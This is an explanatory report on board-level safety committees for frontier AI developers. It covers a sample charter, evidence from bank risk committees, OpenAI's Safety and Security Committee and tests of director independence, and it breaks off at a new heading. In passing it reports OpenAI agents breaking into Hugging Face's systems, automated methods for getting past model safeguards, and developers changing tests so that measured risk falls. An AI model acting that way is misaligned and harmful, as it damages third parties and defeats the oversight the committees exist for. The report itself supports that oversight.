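
The best argument against having the committee approve training runs is that directors who approve every run become managers and can no longer judge the result from outside. Approval also takes time, so the company may fall behind competitors that don't wait for their directors. A charter can reduce both problems by limiting what the committee decides. Executives choose what to build and when to propose a release, and the committee confirms only that the model is within limits it approved earlier.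 Smaller experiments need no confirmation.

### A one-page charter

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides a charter's contents into purpose, rights and duties. The paper is about ethics boards that advise a company, but the division is useful for a board committee too. The charter below covers all three and would meet the Accord's requirements for a board committee. "Escalation triggers" are events or measurements, fixed in advance, that require staff to tell the committee or stop work.

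1. **Purpose.** The committee oversees how the company prevents its frontier models from causing severe harm to people. It has no other function.
2. **Scope.** This charter covers the company, its subsidiaries and its contractors, from the planning of a training run to the withdrawal of a model. A frontier model is one that uses more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, or any other model that the committee or the head of safety names.
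3. **Members.** The committee has at least three directors, who all pass the independence test that the board adopted before choosing them. At least one has managed severe technical hazards. The chair leads neither the board nor another committee.
4. **Meetings.** The committee meets at least every two months, and within two days of an escalation trigger. Members spend part of each meeting without executives.
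5. **Limits.** Each year the committee approves the safety framework, including its danger thresholds and escalation triggers, and a rehearsed incident plan. No change takes effect without its approval.
6. **Decisions.** Executives may not start training a frontier model, open it to staff or release it until the committee confirms in writing that it is within the approved limits. Silence does not count as confirmation. The committee may order a pause at any time. Only the full board may reverse a decision, by a recorded vote with written reasons.
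7. **Head of safety.** The head of safety reports to the committee and the chief executive. The committee approves this person's appointment, pay and dismissal.
8. **Information.** The committee decides what reports it receives. It may inspect any record, question any employee or contractor in private, and hire advisers at the company's expense. Any employee may contact the chair directly.
9. **Auditors.** The committee appoints the external auditor and alone may dismiss it. It receives reports directly from the internal and external auditors, and follows each problem until the external auditor confirms the repair.
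10. **Records and changes.** The minutes include reasons and dissents, and the external auditor reads them every year. Only a majority of the board's independent directors may amend this charter. The company publishes it, and any amendment, within 30 days.

The figures in this text are judgement calls, except for 10²⁶ calculations, which comes from California's frontier AI law. A computing threshold is easy to check before training starts, but it can miss a dangerous model that needed less computing, so clause 2 lets the head of safety add other models. Meeting every two months is already demanding for part-time directors, but a company that trains several large models a year may need monthly meetings.

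Clause 6 will probably cause the most argument. A board that won't accept it could instead require executives to notify the committee ten days before each step and let them go ahead unless the committee objects. That version is weaker because busy directors can let the deadline pass, but they would still have a chance to stop a model before it does harm.

### Drafting faults that leave a charter empty

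A long charter can still change nothing. The most common fault is that it tells the committee to "review", "discuss" or "consider" matters without requiring a decision. A committee can then review a safety framework that it thinks is dangerous, record its concerns and have no further duty. Wherever one of these verbs appears, the drafter should add what happens if the members are dissatisfied.

Words such as "material" and "as appropriate", like Alphabet's "as needed", let executives decide what the committee hears. A list of escalation triggers solves most of this problem, provided the committee controls the list. Otherwise, a team that expects its model to fail a test can propose a looser threshold and truthfully report that the model passed.

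A charter can also bring directors in too late. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board for police technology. Schuett and colleagues describe how nine of its eleven members resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Axon's board was only advisory, but a committee of directors can also be consulted too late if its charter covers releases and omits the announcements that come before them. A release is much harder to delay once the chief executive has promised customers a launch date, so executives should get the confirmation in clause 6 before they announce one.

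Committees can also make it harder to tell who is responsible. Bowman said the Federal Reserve's supervisory committees had become "a source for plausible deniability", according to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*. A safety committee could likewise let a company's executives answer criticism by pointing out that the directors had seen the papers. Written confirmations make this harder because they show who agreed to what and on what evidence.

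The last fault is that the board can quietly replace the charter. Meta's board did this in 2025, when its reorganisation dropped the duty to oversee AI development. The amendment rule in clause 10 wouldn't have prevented the change if the independent directors had agreed to it, but it would have required the company to publish the new wording within a month, while shareholders and staff could still ask why the board had removed the duty.

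## Whether bank risk committees reduced risk

An AI company that copies bank rules for its safety committee assumes those rules did some good in banks, but the evidence is mixed. Banks with strong risk management before the 2008 crisis came through it better than others, but banks that set up a risk committee because Congress required one did not become measurably safer. JPMorgan, Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse all had risk committees when they suffered some of the worst losses of recent years.

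### Banks with strong controls before the crisis

The best-known evidence in favour of risk committees comes from Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. They studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. From company filings for 1994 to 2009 they scored each bank on six features:

- whether it had a CRO
- whether the CRO was an executive officer
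- whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives
- how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one

They combined the six features into one index, using a statistical method that gives most weight to those that tend to occur together. Their main measure of risk was "tail risk", a bank's average share-price fall on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The typical bank's tail risk was 4.7%.

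Banks with higher index scores had lower tail risk the following year. An increase of one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average bank and one with stronger controls than five in six of its peers, was associated with 5% to 13% lower tail risk. That would reduce the typical bad-day fall from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%. The larger estimate came from comparing each bank with itself over time. Banks that scored well in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008.

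Because four of the six features in the index describe the CRO, Ellul and Yerramilli also tested the two committee features separately from the CRO's relative pay. In the two crisis years, better committees accounted for most of the link with fewer bad loans and lower tail risk, while higher relative pay for the CRO was associated with higher profits. Over the full period from 1995 to 2010, neither had a significant link with tail risk when the researchers compared each bank with itself over time, so the evidence for committees on their own comes mostly from the crisis.

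The chief risk officer's (CRO's) reporting line also seems to matter. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) covers 372 US banks, with details of reporting lines for 85 of the larger ones. Between July 2007 and December 2008, banks whose CRO reported directly to the board had better share returns and return on equity than other banks. Banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive did worse. Having a dedicated risk committee made no significant difference.

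These results measure shareholder returns, not how much risk a bank took. They also cover only 18 months of crisis, when caution benefited shareholders. Aebi and colleagues pointed out that a powerful CRO might reduce returns during a boom and that investors might then punish the bank for it.

### Why cautious banks confuse the results

A cautious chief executive might hire a powerful chief risk officer, welcome former bankers onto the risk committee and refuse to buy risky mortgages. The bank would then have a strong committee and do well in a crisis, even if the committee never changed a decision. In a study comparing banks with strong and weak committees, the effect of the chief executive's caution could easily look like the effect of the committee.

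Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of this in their own data. After Russia defaulted on its debt in 1998, bank shares around the world fell sharply. The American banks whose shares fell most that year had weaker risk controls than other banks over the next decade, and they did not strengthen them any faster. This looks more like a lasting difference in culture between banks than a response to bad experience, which should have led the worst-hit banks to improve most.

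To get around the problem, the two researchers predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000. A bank may copy its peers' controls, but its peers' choices should not otherwise affect its own risk. Strong controls were still linked to lower risk. But banks of similar size have other things in common that could affect their risk. For example, a 1999 law that let banks expand into new businesses may have affected large banks more than small ones. The researchers claimed only that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not explain the whole result.

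### What happened when Congress required committees

A legal requirement offers a better test because the banks it affects did not choose to have a committee. If committees reduce risk, then risk should fall at the banks that had to add one, compared with similar banks that did not. The Dodd-Frank Act created this situation, because listed banks above its original $10 billion threshold had until 2015 to set up a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion needed a CRO as well. Some banks already complied. Fifth Third Bancorp in Cincinnati, for example, had started its committee in 2002, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?*

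*Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, by Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, uses two methods. The first compares banks that the Act forced to add a committee or a CRO with banks that already had one, before and after the change. Both groups faced the Act's other new rules, such as stress tests, so the comparison should cancel out the effects of those rules if they were the same for both groups. The second compares banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it, which the requirement did not cover. These banks had between $3 billion and $17 billion in assets and were otherwise fairly alike.

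*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports 120 versions of these tests on data from 2005 to 2018, using measures such as share-price volatility, bad loans and the chance of default. Of the results, 83% were not statistically significant, 3% pointed to significantly lower risk, about as many as chance alone might produce, and 14% pointed to higher risk.

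One possible explanation for the increases in risk is that directors who trust their bank's controls let it take on more profitable risk, which is a reasonable choice for a bank. A less comfortable explanation comes from research by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, which is mentioned in an earlier version of the study, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019). They found that banks used more derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer, and called this "moral licensing", meaning that people who feel they have done something responsible allow themselves more freedom afterwards.

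Banks in general became safer after the Act, according to the 2019 version, but the committees don't seem to have been the reason. The average bank's annual report used the word "risk" about 170 times in 2005 and 322 times in 2015. According to a summary by Drexel LeBow, the business school where one of the researchers works, this growing attention to risk was unrelated to the committee and CRO requirements.

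The test works best for banks near $10 billion in assets, which are small compared with JPMorgan, and there were too few banks near $50 billion to run the threshold comparison for CROs. The researchers could check whether a committee was separate, had an independent chair and met every quarter, but they could not judge from public biographies whether its members understood risk, so a weak committee could count as compliant. Someone checking an AI company's committee from its public filings would have the same difficulty.

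The study doesn't contradict the earlier work on strong controls, because the two measured different things. Ellul and Yerramilli wanted to know how strong a bank's controls were, and they counted some chief credit and compliance officers as chief risk officers and joint audit and risk committees as risk committees. Dodd-Frank could ensure that a committee existed, but it could do much less to make the committee strong.

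### Banks that volunteered and banks that complied

The most recent large study, *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026), used data on listed US banks from 2003 to 2018 and looked separately at banks that adopted risk committees voluntarily and banks that were forced to. The share of banks with a risk committee rose from 5% in 2003 to 71% in 2018. Those that adopted one voluntarily before the Act tended to be large, complex banks with thin capital cushions, which had the most to gain from close attention to risk.

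Banks that were forced to add a risk committee showed no fall in risk afterwards. Banks that set one up voluntarily had smaller losses on their worst days, although their shares were more volatile overall. Members' expertise seemed to make more difference. Among the voluntary adopters, banks where half the committee had a background in risk or finance had bad loans about 0.25 percentage points lower, as a share of assets, than banks where no member did. That gap is large, since bad loans averaged only 0.5% of assets at banks with risk committees in 2006. But at banks that added a committee after the Act, more expertise was associated with higher loan losses.

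Stulz and colleagues found no difference in risk during the crisis between large banks that had a risk committee in 2006 and those that did not, even after accounting for expertise. This result is harder to reconcile with the earlier studies. The comparison had only 77 observations, and they counted any master's degree in business as expertise. But they also tested a narrower question than Ellul and Yerramilli, whose favourable crisis result may have depended on which features went into their index.

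One of the researchers interviewed the chairs of 14 bank risk committees in 2017. Most described active committees. They spoke to the chief risk officer without the chief executive present, and none wanted to return the committee's work to the audit committee. On average, though, they said regulatory matters took up 54% of meeting time, and they rated how often they disagreed with management on risk policy at 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. The low rating could mean that executives brought sensible proposals, or that directors rarely pressed them. Chairs who agree to a two-hour interview about their own committees are also unlikely to say that those committees simply approve what management proposes.

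These studies compare averages, so they can't explain why a particular committee missed a danger. Investigators have described three cases in detail.

### JPMorgan in 2012

In the first half of 2012, traders in JPMorgan's chief investment office, the unit that invested the bank's spare deposits, lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives. JPMorgan had a chief risk officer and a board risk policy committee with three members. James Crown, the chair, ran his family's investment company. David Cote was chief executive of Honeywell, an industrial manufacturer, and Ellen Futter was president of the American Museum of Natural History. Critics pointed out that none of the three had worked as a risk manager at a bank.

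There were many warnings. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that the unit had breached its risk limits more than 330 times in four months. In late January the bank had started using a new model that roughly halved the unit's measured risk, while the traders were making their positions much larger. The bank's investigators later found that a spreadsheet in the model mistakenly divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the portfolio look less volatile than it was.

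Executives did not tell the directors about these problems in time. When JPMorgan settled with the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2013, it admitted that senior managers had failed to tell the board's audit committee what they had learned about weak controls in the unit.

The risk policy committee mainly lacked information. It had enough power, since it could have questioned the head of any unit. Skill probably mattered too, because a director who knew how banks measure risk would have been more likely to ask for a report whenever a unit changed its model. Shareholders still seem to have held the committee's three directors responsible. Each was re-elected in May 2013 with less than 60% of the vote, and Cote and Futter left the board that summer.

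### Silicon Valley Bank in 2023

Silicon Valley Bank held deposits for technology start-ups and put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. On 9 March 2023 customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

The bank had no CRO for about eight months of 2022, while its interest-rate problem was getting worse. The board's risk committee met 18 times that year, up from seven the year before. By Ellul and Yerramilli's measure, this would be a very active committee, but frequent meetings can also be a sign that a company is in trouble.

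In April 2023, the Federal Reserve published a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, led by Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision. Barr concluded that management had not given the directors adequate information and that the directors had not held executives to account. When the bank's models showed too much risk, managers changed the assumptions behind them. The bank had also tied senior executives' pay to short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk.

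Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee had more warning than JPMorgan's did. In May 2022 supervisors told the bank that its board oversight, risk management and internal audit were deficient, and by the time it failed it had 31 open supervisory findings. Directors could also see that the bank had no chief risk officer. They had the power to insist on an interim one, cut bonuses or order the bank to reduce its interest-rate risk. They mainly lacked the will to use that power, though some may not have understood how quickly depositors could leave. Barr also criticised the Federal Reserve for being slow to recognise the problems and make the bank fix them.

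### Credit Suisse and Archegos in 2021

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when Archegos, the trader Bill Hwang's private investment firm, could not cover its losses on borrowed money. The bank had earned less than $20 million from Archegos the year before. The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for the bank's board and published its report that July.

The lawyers found that the bank's risk systems had worked, showing that its potential exposure to Archegos was more than ten times the limit. A committee of managers discussed the client in September 2020 and again in early March 2021, but did not force it to put up more collateral. Staff proposed stricter terms but let Archegos keep putting off the discussion. The most senior executives learned how large the exposure was only as Archegos was collapsing.

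The board's risk committee lacked information. The managers below it had the figures and the authority to act, but they didn't want to lose a client. Directors can't follow every client of a global bank, but they could have asked for a list of every limit that staff had exceeded for more than a month. That list would have been short enough to read and would have included Archegos. Andreas Gottschling, the committee's chair, dropped his bid for re-election shortly before the shareholders' meeting in April 2021.

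### How far the evidence applies to AI companies

The closest parallel for an AI company is probably a bank that added its committee because of Dodd-Frank. The Accord is voluntary, but some of its signatories might not have chosen a safety committee on their own. If they behave like the banks that were required to add one, the committee will change little. The better results at banks that added committees voluntarily were associated with members' expertise, which the Accord does not mention.

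In two of the bank failures, the bank also changed how it measured risk. JPMorgan adopted a new model and Silicon Valley Bank adopted new assumptions, and in both cases measured risk fell while actual risk grew. AI developers have more ways to do this, because they can change the tests or the tools a model has during them. A committee that approves danger thresholds should therefore also approve changes to the tests used to apply them, and see the old and new results side by side.

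The studies themselves don't transfer as well to AI companies. Researchers measured bank risk mostly through share prices and loan losses, which would miss most of the harm an AI model does to outsiders. Nobody could repeat the Dodd-Frank study with six companies and a few years of data. Banks have recorded their loan losses for generations, while AI developers have so far reported only a handful of serious incidents and decide themselves which ones to count.

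Banks also have supervisors, who can order changes, so it was hard for a reluctant bank to keep a committee that did nothing. Supervision took up more than half of the committees' time, according to the chairs in the 2017 interviews, so an AI company's committee would have more freedom to set its own agenda. But it was supervisors who documented Silicon Valley Bank's problems nearly a year before it failed. The closest equivalent to a supervisor for an AI company's committee will be the Accord's external auditor, which the company itself hires.

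## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee since 2024

When OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) began in May 2024, it could only make recommendations, and its members included the chief executive. It can now halt the release of a model, and OpenAI has promised two state governments that the committee will keep that power. Its chair has testified that it twice formally asked for delays. But OpenAI has not published the document defining the committee's powers or any record of its meetings, so outsiders can judge how the committee is designed much better than how it has performed.

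### A committee that included the chief executive

OpenAI's board formed the committee on 28 May 2024. Earlier that month, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had resigned. They had led the company's research on controlling AI systems far more capable than today's, and Leike had said publicly that safety was losing out to products. OpenAI had also just begun training its next frontier model.

OpenAI (2024) announced that four directors would lead the committee. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, was the committee's first chair. The others were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Five senior employees were also members: the chief scientist and the heads of security, safety systems, alignment science and preparedness (the team that tests models for dangerous abilities).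 Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. In August the board added Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. According to OpenAI (2024), his research team had found automated ways to get past language models' safeguards.

This membership meant that the people who ran OpenAI's safeguards were helping to judge them. The EU's rules for bank risk committees would have barred Altman from serving. The five employees brought knowledge that outside directors lacked, and the committee gave them direct access to the board. But they worked for Altman, so any of them who thought a model unsafe might have had to contradict him in a committee meeting.

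The board gave the committee 90 days to evaluate and further develop OpenAI's safeguards, after which the committee would make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI would then publish an update on the recommendations the board adopted, so outsiders would not learn which ones it had rejected. The 90 days ended on 26 August, and OpenAI published the results three weeks later.

### The recommendations of September 2024

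In *An update on our safety & security practices*, dated 16 September 2024, OpenAI listed recommendations in five areas and said it was adopting them.

| Area | What OpenAI said it would do |
|---|---|
| Independent governance | Make the SSC an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Kolter, with authority to delay a release |
| Security | Restrict which employees can see which information, hire more people for round-the-clock security, and consider an industry centre for sharing information about threats |
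| Transparency | Look for more ways to explain its safety work, beyond the "system cards" that describe a model's risks and test results |
| Outside organisations | Seek more independent testing, and work with safety organisations, government laboratories and the US and UK AI safety institutes |
| One safety framework | Set clear criteria for launching a model, in a framework that the committee approves |

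The three middle rows mostly describe aims, or work that OpenAI had already started, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company kept to them. The measures in the first and last rows changed who makes decisions. The power to approve the safety framework is similar to the power that US rules give a bank's risk committee over risk policies, and it lets directors set limits before anyone has a particular launch to defend.

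The new committee's four members were Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Altman, Taylor and the five employees were no longer on it. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests of major models, and it would receive regular reports on current and future models and on problems found after release.

OpenAI initially said the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", which left it unclear whether its four directors could delay a release without the other directors, one of whom was Altman. By February 2025, OpenAI had dropped the reference to the full board. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* stated that the SSC could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

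The September announcement also mentioned that the committee had reviewed the launch criteria and safety results for o1, a new model. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September, and the board's resolution on the committee's authority is dated 15 September, so the old committee, with Altman still a member, probably did the review.

### What OpenAI promised Delaware and California

Until 2025 the committee existed at the discretion of OpenAI's board, but the company's restructuring made the committee's position more secure. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which later set up a business under its control to raise money and sell products. In December 2024 the company proposed turning that business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control, leaving the nonprofit to do charitable work. Because state attorneys general supervise charities, OpenAI could proceed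 only if those of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it is based, did not object.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed to OpenAI's recapitalization in October 2025, on conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new corporation, OpenAI Group. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists that state's conditions, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains nearly the same ones in more detail. Both sets of conditions keep the Safety and Security Committee as a committee of the Foundation's board.

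This creates a legal puzzle. A board committee normally borrows its authority from its own board, but the engineers who train OpenAI's models work for the Group, which has a board of its own. The agreements connect the committee to the Group in three ways:

- A contract between the Foundation and the Group gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security.
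- The Group's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, requires its directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues. They may not weigh the financial interests of shareholders.
- The Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors, and it can remove them.

If the committee blocked a model that the Group expected to earn billions of dollars, Group directors who objected could not argue that the delay would cost too much. They would have to argue that releasing the model served the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most work) benefits all of humanity. A determined director could make that argument, for instance by claiming that a less careful competitor would otherwise get ahead. The clause therefore rules out the most obvious commercial objection, but commercial pressure could still influence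 the decision.

The Foundation's control over the Group's directors also has a limit. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the restructuring, pointed out in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that other shareholders can remove Group directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

The clearest power the agreements give the committee is to require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when a model is within the company's risk thresholds. Under any system of thresholds, a model can pass every planned test and still worry the people who know it best, and a committee that could act only on a failed test would have to allow its release.

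The committee's chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on the Group's board. The chair may attend all meetings of that board and its committees as a non-voting observer, and receives the information the Group's directors regularly receive, plus any additional information they get on safety and security. Both states named Kolter as the first chair. The other members can serve on both boards, as D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman do.

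Either state could take action against OpenAI over a breach, and California's agreement sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court. Neither party can end that agreement without the other's written consent. OpenAI's board therefore has less freedom to weaken its committee than Meta's board had in 2025. But the Foundation only has to give California advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority, and it doesn't have to tell the public.

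The attorneys general also have limited contact with the committee. The Foundation directors who must be available to meet California's office twice a year belong to a different committee, Mission & Strategy. Senior managers of the Group are available every quarter. A state lawyer who wanted to know whether the SSC had seen a model's test results might first have to ask someone who was not at the SSC's meetings.

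### The committee's powers in OpenAI's safety frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, describes how the company makes safety decisions. It covers risks of "severe harm", by which OpenAI means an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage running into hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The framework calls for halting further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has worked out what those safeguards should be.

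The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, recommends what safeguards a model needs. Senior executives approve or reject its recommendations, and the SSC oversees their decisions. If the advisory group asked for another month of work on a model's cyber safeguards and the executives refused, the SSC would be the next check, provided it heard about the refusal.

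OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), it shows how the company meets California's frontier AI law and the EU's Code of Practice, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. Together, the two frameworks allow the committee to see the processes behind executives' decisions, demand reports, reverse decisions and require a halt.

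The older Preparedness Framework does not include the halt, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), which reviewed how far OpenAI had kept its promises to the two states. By September 2026 OpenAI had not revised the framework to reflect the restructuring, so it also did not distinguish between the Foundation and the Group. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that it needed a broader approach, but the reason it gave was the behaviour of its newer models.

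The two frameworks also differ in legal weight and in which models they cover. OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy a California law under which a developer that breaks its own published framework can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Not For Private Gain found that this framework mostly covers models released to outsiders, whereas the Preparedness Framework also covers models that only OpenAI's staff use.

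One uncertainty in the written powers is whether a release needs the committee's approval or only the absence of an objection. A board that copies these powers should settle this. The agreements with the states refer to an approval right, which suggests that the Group must wait for the committee to approve. In the Preparedness Framework, executives decide and the committee oversees, which suggests that a launch can go ahead unless the members object. The word "effective" before "approval right" could fit either reading, and OpenAI has never fully described the other guide, "current practice prior to the Recapitalization".

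The second uncertainty is whether the committee can halt training. It oversees "model development and deployment", which includes training. But its explicit power to halt refers to the release of models or AI systems, and a model that is still in training or used only by staff has not been released. The contract between the Foundation and the Group may settle this. California's attorney general was to receive a copy, but OpenAI has not published the contract.

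### The present members and Paul Christiano

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He contributed to the method, now used for most chatbots, of training models on people's ratings of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later worked for the US government's centre for testing frontier models. He remains a senior adviser there and will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI.

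Christiano, like Kolter, will be a non-voting observer on the Group's board. His appointment also bears on OpenAI's promise to Delaware and California that, within a year of the restructuring, which closed on 28 October 2025, it would have a second Foundation director who did not serve on the Group's board. Not For Private Gain had listed this promise as outstanding. Delaware's wording asks for two such directors, including the chair, and Christiano is the second. California's wording refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit). Read literally, that could mean someone who was already on the Foundation's board in October 2025, and Christiano was not. California may well accept a newcomer, since the purpose of the clause seems to have been to add a second independent director.

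The committee probably has five members now. OpenAI named four in September 2024, and O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, still counted four just after the restructuring. All four were on the Foundation's board in September 2026, when Christiano joined.

| Member | Background | Also on the Group's board |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Professor of computer science, Carnegie Mellon | No, observer |
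| Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher, government adviser | No, observer |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of US Cyber Command | Yes |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Yes |

Christiano's arrival changes the committee's expertise more than its balance of votes. Until then only Kolter had spent a career in machine learning research, so the other members would have struggled to judge a disagreement between him and OpenAI's engineers. They can now consult a second specialist. But if the committee decides by majority, the three members who also sit on the Group's board can outvote the two who don't.

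The committee's work also extends beyond the catastrophic risks that the Preparedness Framework focuses on. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee considers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including the effect of chatbots on people's mental health and the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

### Two formal requests for delay

When O'Brien asked in late 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, he testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had asked for more information before its final review many other times, which had also delayed the model. He said that nobody had pushed back.

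Not For Private Gain quoted this testimony from the court transcript and counted it as evidence that OpenAI was keeping its promise about the committee's power to halt releases. The group is a critic of the company, so its verdict carries some weight. The testimony also indicates that the committee looks at models before launch and that directors' questions can slow a launch without a formal decision. Barr's review of Silicon Valley Bank found that directors there did much less with similar powers.

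Kolter gave less evidence of the committee's strength, since he described requests rather than orders. He did not identify the models, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the delays lasted or whether the committee got the changes it wanted. The absence of pushback has at least two explanations. Executives may accept that the committee has the last word, or the requests may have been too modest to fight over. Only a delay that made OpenAI give up something important, such as an announced launch date, would show which is closer to the truth. There is no public record of the committee ordering a halt over executives' objections.

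The committee also has a role in investigating incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A spokesperson said OpenAI was reviewing the attack with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean...* (2026). It is not public how much staff had told the committee about earlier warning signs.

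### What OpenAI has not published

The closest thing the committee has to a charter is the resolution of 15 September 2024. The California agreement calls it a "Unanimous Written Consent" and quotes one sentence from it.

| Subject | On record | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | One quoted sentence of the 2024 resolution | The rest of it |
| Approval right | That the agreements require one | The contract, including what counts as "safety and security" |
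| Meetings | That the committee reviews models before launch | Dates, agendas and minutes |
| Votes | Nothing | Whether members vote, and how they have voted |
| Staff | The Foundation made its first full-time hires in early 2026 | Whether anyone works for the committee |
| Budget | The Group must give the Foundation reasonable support free of charge | Any sum set aside for the committee |
| Requests for delay | Two formal requests, and other delays caused by questions | Which models, for what reasons and for how long |
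| Halts | None known | Whether the committee has ever ordered one |

OpenAI has reasonable grounds to keep the committee's minutes confidential. Minutes that discussed how a model had bypassed its safeguards could help an attacker, and members may speak more freely if the minutes stay private. The case for secrecy is much weaker for the resolution and the contract, because a list of powers reveals nothing about any model. Alphabet and Meta publish charters of this kind. Since OpenAI does not, outsiders cannot tell whether its 2025 agreements with the attorneys general gave the committee new powers or only put existing ones in writing. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed the authority the committee already had.

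In 2025 Not For Private Gain proposed that the attorneys general require a written record, made at the time, of how the committee reached each important decision. The states could read it without publishing it, as examiners can with a bank's minutes. The record would also give committee members some protection if a model they had cleared later did serious harm.

The lack of staff may handicap the committee more than the missing documents do. Five part-time directors cannot check the work of a company with thousands of employees by reading its summaries. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode and one of OpenAI's sharper critics, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire people. Nearly a year later, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that anyone at the Foundation worked on overseeing the Group. At the Musk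 trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the Group as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, and the Group does employ the safety researchers, but the description was odd because the Foundation's committee is supposed to check that the Group gets safety right.

OpenAI has already agreed to a way to fix this. Under its agreement with California, the Group must give the Foundation, without charge, the employees, technology and other support it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could therefore ask for a few engineers of its own, with access to models in training, and the Foundation's directors could insist on this if the Group's executives refused.

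## Keeping the committee independent of executives and investors

The Accord does not define "independent", so each board has to choose its own test. One option is the test in stock exchange rules, which screens out directors who recently worked for the company well. It is much weaker on investors who also sell to the company, and it does not cover who can remove a director. These gaps matter at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alphabet, though for different reasons.

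### Five tests of independence

To judge a candidate's independence, a board can check their employment, family, business dealings and shareholding, as well as who appoints them and who can remove them. Nasdaq, which lists Alphabet, Meta and, since November 2026, Anthropic, has rules covering the first three and, in part, shareholding.

| Test | Nasdaq's rule for an independent director | Ties the rule allows |
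|---|---|---|
| Employment | No job at the company in the past three years, and no more than $120,000 in other pay from it in any 12 months of that period, apart from board fees | A former employee who left four years ago and kept shares |
| Family | No close relative who was an executive officer in the past three years | A sibling who leads a research team below that rank |
| Business dealings | No senior role or controlling stake in a firm whose trade with the company exceeds 5% of the seller's yearly revenue, or $200,000 if that is more | Very large contracts with very large firms |
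| Shareholding | No limit, except that audit committee members may not be affiliates of the company, which holders of 10% or less usually are not | Shares in the company, its suppliers or its competitors |
| Appointment and removal | None | A director whom the chief executive can vote out |

Nasdaq also requires the board to decide that the director has no other relationship that would interfere with independent judgement. This could catch an unusual conflict, but the candidate's colleagues make the decision. The New York Stock Exchange has similar rules, with a lower cap on business dealings of 2% of revenue, or $1 million.

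### Suppliers, customers and directors with AI businesses

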